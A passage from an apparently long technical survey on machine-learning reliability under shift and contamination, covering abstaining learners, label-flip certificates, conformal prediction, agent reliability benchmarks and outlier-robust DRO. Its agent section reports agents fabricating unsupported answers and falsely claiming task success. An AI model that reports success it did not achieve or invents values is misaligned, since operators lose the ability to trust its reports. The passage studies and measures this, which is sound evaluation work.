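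A shift can also change how often the learner abstains. If most new patients have readings spread evenly between 4.5 and 6.5, the gap from 5 to 6 covers half of them instead of 10%. Balcan and colleagues measure this effect with the coefficient

Θ = max over r ≥ ε of (share of new data on which rules within distance r of the true rule disagree) / r,

where the distance between two rules is the share of the original data on which they differ. With enough training data, the expected share of new cases that receive a guarantee is at least 1 − Θε − δ, where δ is a small probability of an unrepresentative training sample.

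In one of their examples, the original inputs are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the new inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the true threshold is 0. Rules within distance r of the true threshold can disagree only on inputs between −r and r. That interval contains a fraction 2r of the original inputs but only r of the new ones, so Θ falls from 2 to 1 and the limit on abstentions halves.

The 2023 paper also gives each answer a radius within which changes to the input cannot make the answer wrong. In the blood-test example with clean training data, a reading of 3.5 is 1.5 away from the gap, so a measurement error smaller than 1.5 cannot make the answer "healthy" wrong. Allowing for one altered training label moves the edge of the gap to 4 and reduces the radius to 0.5.

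If no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee is weaker. A guaranteed answer then agrees with every low-error rule, but all of those rules could be wrong about the same rare case. The 2023 paper left open how to implement the method efficiently for neural networks.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the assumption of a perfect rule in a different setting, where cases arrive one at a time and an adversary can insert arbitrary inputs among the ordinary ones. The learner may abstain on the inserted inputs without penalty but doesn't know which they are. Montasser's algorithm uses pairs of rules that bound the possible answers from below and above, and it abstains where the two rules in a pair disagree. Over T cases, both its abstentions on ordinary inputs and its errors beyond those of the best rule grow roughly as T^(2/3), so both become a smaller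 share of all cases as T grows.

Montasser cites proofs that, for certain simple classes of rules, a learner that doesn't know the distribution must make on the order of √T errors or √T unnecessary abstentions in T cases, even when a perfect rule exists. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 in 10,000 cases.

### Certificates against flipped training labels

A certificate against flipped labels guarantees that a prediction would stay the same if someone changed up to r training labels, but the prediction can still be wrong. For example, a model that predicts "healthy" for every patient never changes its prediction, yet it is wrong about every sick patient.

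Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced the first such certificates for individual predictions. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, retraining, and repeating this many times. The final answer is the majority vote of the resulting models. If a share p of them votes for it, the answer cannot change as long as

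r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

With p = 0.999, the certificate covers one flip at q = 0.1 and eight at q = 0.3. More noise makes the original labels matter less, but it also tends to make the vote closer, and if p falls to 0.99 at q = 0.3, the certificate covers only four flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided the retraining by fitting a linear classifier to fixed features. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they could calculate a bound on the vote directly. On a task with 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish, 23 targeted label flips were enough to change an undefended model's answer on more than 99% of test pictures. The certified model was right on 81.3% of the pictures, with a guarantee that 23 flips could not change those answers. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 50% certified accuracy at 175 flips, which is only 0.35% of the training labels.

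A later method splits the training data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each, so a flipped label can affect only one vote. If 100 classifiers vote 70 to 30, 19 flips cannot overturn the result. This assumes that a single flip is enough to change a classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic. If each classifier could withstand two flips, changing 20 votes would take 60 flips. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) develops exact certificates, which give the true number of flips an answer can withstand instead of a lower bound.

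### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one, a probability known as coverage. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) describes the standard method:

1. Set aside n labelled calibration examples that play no part in training.
2. Give each a score that is higher when the model's prediction fits the label badly, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
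3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the acceptable share of misses.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, and the target is 80% coverage. The threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If a patient's three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, the set contains the first two.

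The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the ten examples (nine calibration examples and the new one) is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets.

Coverage is an average over cases. If a method covers 92% of common cases and 52% of rare ones, its coverage is 90% when rare cases make up 5% of the data. It falls to 86% when they make up 15%.

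Under covariate shift, a developer can restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration example by the density ratio w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x), which is how much more common that input is in the new data. The threshold becomes the lowest score at which the calibration examples with that score or lower hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new case's weight, computed with the same ratio.

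In the example, suppose the patients with scores of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 are old and the other six are young. Old patients made up a third of the original population but make up two-thirds of the new one, so each old patient has a weight of 2 and each young patient a weight of 0.5. For a new old patient, the total weight, including the patient's own, is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11. The scores up to the threshold must account for 80% of this, or 8.8. Those up to 0.60 account for only 7.0, so the threshold rises to 0.90. The prediction set for the patient with probabilities of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 would now include all three diagnoses. For 90% coverage, the required weight would be 9.9, but all nine scores total only 9.0, so the set would have to contain every label, however unlikely.

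This repair needs the correct density ratio, which developers usually have to estimate. It cannot handle kinds of input missing from the calibration data or correct for concept shift.

**Contaminated calibration data.** Bad calibration examples can make the prediction sets either too small or too large. If 20% of the examples are bad and all have very low scores, a threshold chosen for 90% coverage includes all of them but only 70 of every 80 good examples, or 87.5%. If the bad examples all have very high scores, the threshold falls among their scores and the sets cover nearly every good example.

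In *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, Wang (2026) found both effects in simulations with 20% contamination and a 90% coverage target. Contaminated examples that were unusually easy to predict reduced coverage to 87.1%. When only the labels were corrupted, coverage rose to 99.98% because the prediction intervals became much wider.

Removing suspicious examples helped when the bad ones had unusual inputs. A filter that kept 99% of clean examples and almost no bad ones raised coverage from 87.1% to 89.5%. A stricter filter, which kept 95% of clean examples, raised it to only 88.6% because it also removed clean examples that were hard to predict. When a filter kept clean and bad examples at the same rate, coverage stayed near 87.5%.

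Contamination can also be harmless. Wang mixed employment records from Texas, New York and Florida into calibration data for California. Coverage stayed close to 90% with or without filtering, though the filters barely distinguished the states.

When labels are wrong, calibration guarantees coverage of the noisy labels but not necessarily of the true ones, as *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains. Noise that spreads the labels out usually keeps coverage high but makes the sets larger. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects the threshold when the noise rate is known. Suppose 10% of labels are replaced at random, and sets that cover 90% of true labels contain a random label 30% of the time. Those sets cover 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the noisy labels, so a developer who wants to cover 90% of the true labels should aim for 84% on the noisy data.

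Cleaning the labels is another option. In *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026), reducing label noise from 4.6% to below 0.9% produced smaller sets at all four calibration sizes tested.

### Guarantees against usefulness

The following figures come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods, but they show how many cases a guarantee can leave unresolved.

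| Method and setting | What it guarantees | Cases without a useful guaranteed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable learner, blood-test example, clean data | The answer is right | 10% |
| Reliable learner, one of ten labels possibly altered | The answer is right | 30% |
| Reliable learner, linear rule in nine dimensions, 1% altered | The answer is right | At most 20% |
| Label-flip certificate, CIFAR-10, 175 flips | The answer would not change | 50%, including wrong answers |
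| Conformal prediction, California employment | The set contains the true label 90% of the time | At least 44% |

The last figure follows from the average set size of about 1.44 in Wang's experiment. With only two possible labels, employed or not, at least 44% of the sets must have contained both and given the user no information. Those sets are always right, so all the misses fall on the others. If no set was empty, the sets with a single label were wrong about 18% of the time, even though overall coverage was 90%. A user who reads "90% coverage" as "this answer is 90% likely to be right" would be badly misled.

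Reliable learners give the strongest guarantee, but they are practical mainly for simple classes of rules. For a neural network, conformal prediction is usually better, provided that the calibration data comes from the new distribution and has verified labels. The 250 random labels recommended in the previous section would be enough to start. For a 90% target, the threshold is the 226th lowest of the 250 scores, and actual coverage typically varies by about two percentage points between calibration samples. The developer should then use a separate labelled sample to measure how many prediction sets contain exactly one label and how often that label is wrong, overall and for each important group.

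## Measuring the reliability of language-model agents

Companies that train large language models rarely disclose their training data, so developers who build agents on these models cannot tell which requests resemble that data. An agent's tasks also have many steps, and *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) warns that a misread instruction can affect every later action. An agent may also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next under the same conditions.

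Developers can test an agent on a fixed set of tasks while changing details that should not matter. For example, they can introduce benign shifts by rewording a request, reordering the fields a database returns, renaming a tool parameter or making a tool time out. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) uses "interface drift" for changes to tools after deployment that leave their meaning intact. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. If the model, prompt or tools change, developers should retest the affected parts.

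### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, divide an agent's reliability into these four properties and score each from 0 to 1.

**Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t, then over T tasks

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

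Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on each task, and another always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both are 80% accurate. The first has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, while the second scores 1, because each task contributes either (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 or (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. The chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task is 33% for the first agent and 80% for the second.

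These are the values after very many runs. With five runs per task, the first agent would score about 0.49 on average, because the results of a few runs can agree by chance. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

**Robustness** compares accuracy before and after a change. For reworded requests,

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on original requests, 1).

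The same ratio measures robustness to tool faults and to changed data formats.

**Predictability** depends on the agent's confidence. After each task, the agent states a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The study uses a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

Brier score = 1 − (1/T) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states a confidence of 0.8 is calibrated, but it scores only 0.84 on a scale defined as one minus the Brier score. It would score 0.98 if it stated 0.95 on the tasks it completed and 0.30 on the tasks it failed.

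**Safety** is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the other three properties. It excludes safety because averaging could hide rare disasters.

### How the Princeton study tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks that contained errors. A wrong answer key can make an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident.

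The agents attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero. They then made three kinds of change:

- **Requests.** GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each request in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.
- **Formats.** Parameter names, dates and the layout of responses changed. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
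- **Faults.** Tools timed out, refused connections or returned errors, with a 20% chance of a fault on each call.

The fault test made 20% of calls fail at first, but far fewer failed for good. In the published outline of the code, a failed call gets up to three more attempts, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. A lasting error therefore occurs on only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and about 19% of tasks with ten calls have at least one.

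The small number of airline tasks also limits what repeated runs can show. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in measured accuracy:

variance = (τ² + w/N) / M,

where M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, τ² is the variance of success rates between tasks, and w is the average variance of a single run's outcome on a given task. With 26 tasks and five runs each, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for the agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and 7.8 points for the one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks. With 100 runs per task, the first figure falls to 0.8 points, but the second does not change. The only remedy for the second agent is to test more tasks, and they must represent the work it will do.

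### What the study found

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores of all 15 agents. The lowest and highest scores on each measure are:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency in resource use | 0.68 | 0.81 |
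| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration (1 minus calibration error) | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (area under the ROC curve) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability, excluding safety | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Agents chose similar actions from run to run but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

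Most agents handled faults and new formats well, but they differed more in how well they handled paraphrases. Paraphrasing hurt several models' performance on GAIA but had little effect on most leading models on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer-service tools give an agent few ways to act on a misreading, whereas on the open web a small misunderstanding can lead it to run a completely different search.

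Calibration clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Based on the published scores, for 12 of the 15 agents a developer would get a better Brier score by ignoring the agent's stated confidence and using its average accuracy as the confidence for every task.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

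Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Part of this difference comes from the scales, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, therefore still has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate, at 80.0%, has 0.85. It is fairer to compare each score's distance from perfect. Between these two agents, the error rate falls by about three-quarters and the shortfall in reliability by about half, so reliability still lags, but by less than it appears to from the raw scores.

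### Whether the conclusion holds for newer models

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Princeton University, these models improved noticeably in accuracy but much less in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found a more favourable pattern. They ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each on reproducing the results of scientific papers. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. This is partly arithmetic, because an agent with average accuracy A cannot have an outcome consistency below (2A − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. The agents still judged their own success poorly. They succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence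 of 32.1%, and none clearly did better than chance at telling its successes from its failures.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, which agents carry out by typing computer commands. They treated the first of five runs as the recorded result and checked whether the other four agreed with it.

| Model | Tasks passed in the recorded run | Passes that did not hold in all five runs |
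|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 (58%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 (30%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 (49%) |

In both pairs of versions, the newer model passed more tasks and a larger share of its passes held. This is evidence against the view that consistency hardly improves, but the differences in stability could be due to chance, and the runs came from public leaderboard entries with different software and settings. On a second benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 was less stable than Opus 5.

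Inconsistency is therefore still common in models from late 2026, but it is uncertain whether it is falling more slowly than the error rate. Neither Nadgir and colleagues nor Sediqin and colleagues tested paraphrases, so their results cannot show whether newer models are less sensitive to wording.

Five runs can also give an unstable result. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, 25.3% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. In a second set of runs on 50 of those tasks, 46.0% did. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task has a 59% chance of passing it five times in a row, so five passes are weak evidence that it always succeeds.

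### Unsupported answers and false reports of success

An agent that cannot find or calculate a value may make one up. Sediqin and colleagues checked for this by tracing each answer on Agents' Last Exam to the commands the agent ran and the files it read. They found no legitimate source for the answer in 1 of 22 recorded passes for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an answer earns full marks but gives little reason to expect the agent to be right when the details change.

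Rerunning the benchmark's grading code on the agents' saved work also showed that some of their claims of success were false. Across 97 tasks, the number of confirmed false claims ranged from 17 for Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator who relies on the agent's own report would miss these failures. A false claim does not show that the agent was trying to deceive anyone.

### Problems with the scores

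With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for robustness and 0.50 for predictability has the same average as one that scores 0.80 for all three. The first agent may suit a job where a person checks every result, but its stated confidence is a poor guide to which results need checking. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the weights should depend on the use, and that a brainstorming tool may benefit from inconsistency. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps the measures separate and sets a minimum for each before testing begins. Separate minimums are better for deployment decisions because a high score on one measure cannot make up for a dangerously low score on another.

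An agent can have a high robustness score despite low accuracy. In the Princeton results, an agent with 27.9% accuracy has a robustness score of 0.95, slightly above the 0.94 of an agent with 74.6% accuracy. On paraphrased requests, the weaker agent would be right only about 25% of the time, compared with about 63% for the stronger one. Prompt robustness, the ratio of accuracy on paraphrased requests to accuracy on the original ones, can also hide changes in individual tasks. It is still 1 if rewording makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed. Developers should therefore report accuracy under each condition and compare the results task by task.

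In the Princeton study, GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and judged rule violations. If a paraphrase loses a detail, GPT-4o's mistake can count against the agent. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) used another model to compare about 50 pairs of original and altered text for each of four kinds of change, and found no pair with a clearly different meaning. But finding none in 50 is compatible with up to about 6% of all such pairs differing in meaning, and the model may have missed some differences.

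The severity scale is also inconsistent. The judge's instructions describe scores from 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, a range that includes exposure of personal data, but the safety formula counts them as medium. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including cases where it found nothing wrong. Sediqin and colleagues tested their detector by planting answers in runs it had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 planted answers when they had no source, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's code had written them.

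**Rare severe failures.** An agent that causes a disaster (severity 1) in 1% of tasks has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same as an agent that makes a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. Reporting safety separately from the other properties does not distinguish these agents, because the safety score is an average. Developers should list severe failures individually and set a limit on how often they may occur.

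A small test may not contain any severe failures. Even if all 130 runs of the 26 airline tasks were independent, seeing none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only severe-failure rates above about 2.3%. An airline that handles 10,000 requests a day could still have more than 200 severe failures daily. Testing for rare, severe failures therefore needs many more tasks, chosen to include situations where a mistake would do serious harm.

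### Why these tests do not identify a fault in the training data

The Princeton tests show that an agent is unreliable, but not whether its training data caused the problem. If an agent fails after a request is reworded, the new wording may have been rare in training, or the original may have contained a phrase the model had memorised. The rewording may even have added a trigger that the model learned from poisoned data.

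An agent may also fail because of the software that connects the model to its tools. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 was 94.9% accurate with one such program and 51.3% with another.

Controlled training can provide stronger evidence. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trained an agent with a single tool added to its list, then tested it with a choice between the correct tool and a costlier equivalent. Accuracy was 70.8% when the correct tool came first and 16.5% when the costlier one did. Changing the order of the tools in training reversed the difference, and combining reordering with twin versions of the training examples reduced the gap to between 10 and 14 percentage points. Because changing the training changed the agent's preference, the researchers could trace this weakness to its training data.

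*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests agents without retraining them. It replaces tool names with synonyms, such as "find" for "search", but doesn't change what the tools do. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the agent relies on particular names instead of their meanings. To find out whether the training examples caused this, a developer would have to vary the names in those examples, retrain the agent and repeat the test. Only the company that owns a closed model can do this for the model's original training.

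## Retraining for shift when the data contains outliers

Retraining a model with more weight on the examples it gets wrong is an obvious remedy for failures on rare or shifted cases, but it can also teach the model the errors in its data. When a recorded label is wrong, the model's correct answer is counted as a mistake, and retraining then gives the wrong label more weight.

### Training on the worst case

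Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the objective as

minimise over θ { max over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] },

where θ stands for the model's parameters, z is an example with its label, P is the distribution of the training data, and D measures how far Q is from P. With ρ = 0, Q must equal P and the method is ERM. With a larger ρ, Q can move weight onto the examples with the highest losses.

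DRO suits developers who don't know which groups will become common. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, they can choose ρ so that no group's average loss exceeds the quantity that DRO minimises. In the CVaR version, this quantity is the average loss on the worst α share of examples. Another version, χ²-DRO, allows any reweighting with

½ Σᵢ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1)² ≤ ½(1/α − 1)²,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the weights of example i before and after the change.

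Take the ten losses from the earlier CVaR example: 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 3.0. Suppose the loss of 3.0 comes from a mislabelled example and the loss of 1.4 from a genuine rare case. With α = 20%, the weights are:

| Training method | Mislabelled example | Rare case | Other eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Worst 20% (CVaR) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| χ²-DRO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

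χ²-DRO can put all the weight on one example because this changes the distribution by only ½(0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1) = 4.5, and the limit is 8.

A loss of 3.0 means the model gives the recorded label a probability of 5%. If there are two classes, it gives the true label 95%. The model is right about this example, but half the weight in worst-20% training goes towards changing its answer. More generally, if a share ε of the examples have wrong labels and all of them fall in the worst α share, they receive ε/α of the weight. With 1% wrong labels and α = 5%, they receive 20%.

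### The COMPAS experiment

Zhai and colleagues showed in 2021 that this problem occurs in real data. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, to predict who would reoffend within two years, and measured its accuracy in four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. With the original 5,049 training examples, two DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, both on average and in the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The training loss fell steadily, so the instability did not come from a failure to minimise it.

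The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this with the rest. After five rounds, 4,049 examples remained. DRO was stable on these. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a doctoral thesis that returns to the experiment, reports that both DRO methods also did better than ERM. Finally, the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. ERM lost little accuracy, but both DRO methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

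The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because most were errors the researchers had added themselves. The 1,000 removed examples, a fifth of the data, probably included many correct records of people whose behaviour was hard to predict, since even the best models were right only about 69% of the time. Removing them may have helped DRO partly by making the training task easier.

### How DORO works

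Zhai and colleagues' remedy, distributionally and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), skips the very highest losses and trains on the next highest. The user chooses α and the share ε to skip. With ε = 10% and α = 20%, one step of the CVaR version treats the ten-example batch as follows:

1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Set aside the highest ε share, which here is the example with a loss of 3.0.
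3. Find the threshold η in the earlier CVaR formula for the nine examples left. Here η = 0.8.
4. Keep η fixed and change the parameters slightly to reduce the CVaR.

The CVaR, which is the average loss on the worst 20% of the nine examples, is 0.8 + 5 × 0.6/9 = 1.13. Since 20% of nine is 1.8 examples, the rare case gets 56% of the weight and the example with a loss of 0.8 gets 44%. The mislabelled example gets no weight in this step, but it stays in the dataset and can count again in a later one.

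DORO works here because the wrong label has a higher loss than the rare case. If the rare case had a loss of 3.0 and the wrong label had one of 1.4, the same steps would skip the rare case and give the wrong label 56% of the weight.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the average loss in the worst group is at most the larger of two terms. The first is three times the quantity DORO minimises, and the second is

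(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² limits the average squared loss on clean data. For small groups, this guarantee is weak. With σ = 1, α = 5% and ε = 1%, the second term is 6.0, but no group of that size could have an average loss above σ/√α = 4.5 anyway. The guarantee becomes informative only when ε is below about α/9, or 0.55% in this case.

### Results on CelebA and CivilComments

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on two larger datasets, each with 16 overlapping groups. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the CivilComments task was to detect toxic online comments. The table shows accuracy in percent.

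| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| χ²-DORO | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

On CelebA, CVaR-DORO raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by only 2 points. The other differences between DORO and the matching DRO method are less certain. The two χ² methods are within each other's margin of error on CelebA, and CivilComments had only five runs per method. On COMPAS, DORO's worst-group accuracy was less than half a point higher than ERM's. DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.7 for ERM.

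These results depend on group labels in the validation data. DORO doesn't use them in training, but the researchers used them to choose each model's settings and checkpoint. When they chose checkpoints by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 45.8% for ERM, 45.4% for CVaR-DORO and 22.1% for χ²-DORO. Choosing by CVaR or by DORO's own objective did not help either. A developer using DORO should therefore label the groups in a validation set, even if labelling the whole training set would cost too much.

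The skipped share, ε, also has to be small. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.5% and fell at larger values. Skipping 0.5% of the 162,770 training pictures removes about 814, and the smallest group, blond men, has only 1,387. If nearly all the skipped pictures showed blond men, DORO would ignore over half of the group it is meant to help, so developers should check which examples it skips.

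### How DORO can fail to estimate a mean

Li and colleagues point out that Zhai and colleagues' guarantee covers the exact minimum of the DORO objective. Nobody has proved that the algorithm gets near this minimum, and Li and colleagues give an example in which it fails to estimate a mean, one of the simplest tasks in statistics.

The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and each data point, and α = 100%, so there is no shift to prepare for. DORO then drops the fraction ε of points furthest from the current estimate and moves the estimate towards the mean of the rest. Suppose the data has 10,000 dimensions and the clean points are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in each. Nearly all of them lie about √10,000 = 100 from the true mean. An adversary replaces 1% of the points with copies of a single point that lies 100 from the true mean along the first axis.

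The ordinary mean is now off by about 1. The bad points have a squared distance from it of 99² = 9,801, while clean points average about 10,001. DORO therefore drops clean points and keeps the bad ones, and the estimate stays off by about 1. Starting from the true mean would not help, because the bad points are no further from it than typical clean points are. This error grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, whereas the error of the best robust estimators doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

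This example uses carefully placed outliers, so it doesn't contradict the gains on CelebA. But it means that developers shouldn't rely on DORO against deliberate manipulation, or assume that examples with high losses are the outliers.

### Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

Other researchers have tried to handle contamination and shift with a single set of allowed distributions. Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO minimizes the worst-case loss over all distributions that can be made by replacing a share ε of the training distribution with anything and then moving the result by a Wasserstein distance of up to ρ. If the clean distribution differs from the training data by no more than ε, the set includes the clean distribution and every shift of up to ρ from it.

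Li and colleagues object that the method still trains the model for the worst distribution in this set, which may put even more weight on the outliers. Suppose ρ is zero, so there is no shift, and ε = 10%. If no other possible input has a higher loss, the worst case for the ten-example batch moves all the weight from one of the easiest examples to the hardest, which is the mislabelled one. Its weight rises from 10% to 20%, whereas a robust method would lower it. Li and colleagues consider the approach better suited to outliers in the data in use than to errors in the training data.

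*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) proposes another form of DRO, with an optional step that filters out poorly fitting examples during training. Genuine rare cases can also fit poorly, so this step risks discarding them, as DORO does.

### Treating contamination and shift separately

Li and colleagues' own method first limits the influence of bad training examples, then protects against shifts from the clean distribution P₀. It applies to models, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, that compute a score w·x from the input x and weights w and use a convex loss whose slope with respect to the score never exceeds ζ.

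Suppose a shift can move inputs by an average distance of at most ρ but cannot change labels. Moving an input by a distance t changes its score by at most t‖w‖ and its loss by at most ζt‖w‖. The average loss can therefore rise by at most ρζ‖w‖, and for these models the worst case reaches or comes arbitrarily close to this limit. DRO then reduces to ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights:

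minimise over w { average loss on P₀ + ρζ‖w‖ }.

For logistic regression, ζ = 1. With ρ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 2, the penalty is 0.2.

The developer has only contaminated data, not P₀. To update w, the algorithm needs the average of the inputs after multiplying each by a bounded number that depends on its label and the model's current score. Li and colleagues replace this average with a robust estimate:

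1. Find the direction in which the points vary most.
2. Score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
3. Reduce the weights of the points with the highest scores.
4. Repeat until the points have lost more than a share 2ε of their total weight, then take the weighted mean.

This procedure works on the example where DORO fails. The bad points are no further from the centre than the clean ones, but they all lie in the same direction. They raise the variance along the first axis from 1 to about 100, so the first round finds that axis and removes the bad points.

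With high probability, the resulting model's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times σζ√ε‖w*‖, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the clean inputs in any direction and w* is the best set of weights. Reducing the contamination ε from 4% to 1% halves this bound. Training needs on the order of d/ε examples for d features, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 100,000 for 1,000 features and 1% contamination.

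The guarantee does not cover training a whole neural network, because the loss is not convex in the weights. A developer could apply the method to a network's last layer, but the allowed shifts would then move the network's internal features rather than the original inputs. The guarantee also excludes any change in the share of positive cases, because the allowed shifts cannot change labels. The method gives no extra weight to hard cases, so it cannot replace DORO when a developer is concerned that a rare group will become common.

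### Why extra weight may not change the final model

Extra weight can have no lasting effect even when every label is right. Zhai's thesis proves this for linear models with more parameters than examples. Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples:

- x₁ = (1, 0, 0) with y₁ = 1
- x₂ = (0, 1, 0) with y₂ = −1

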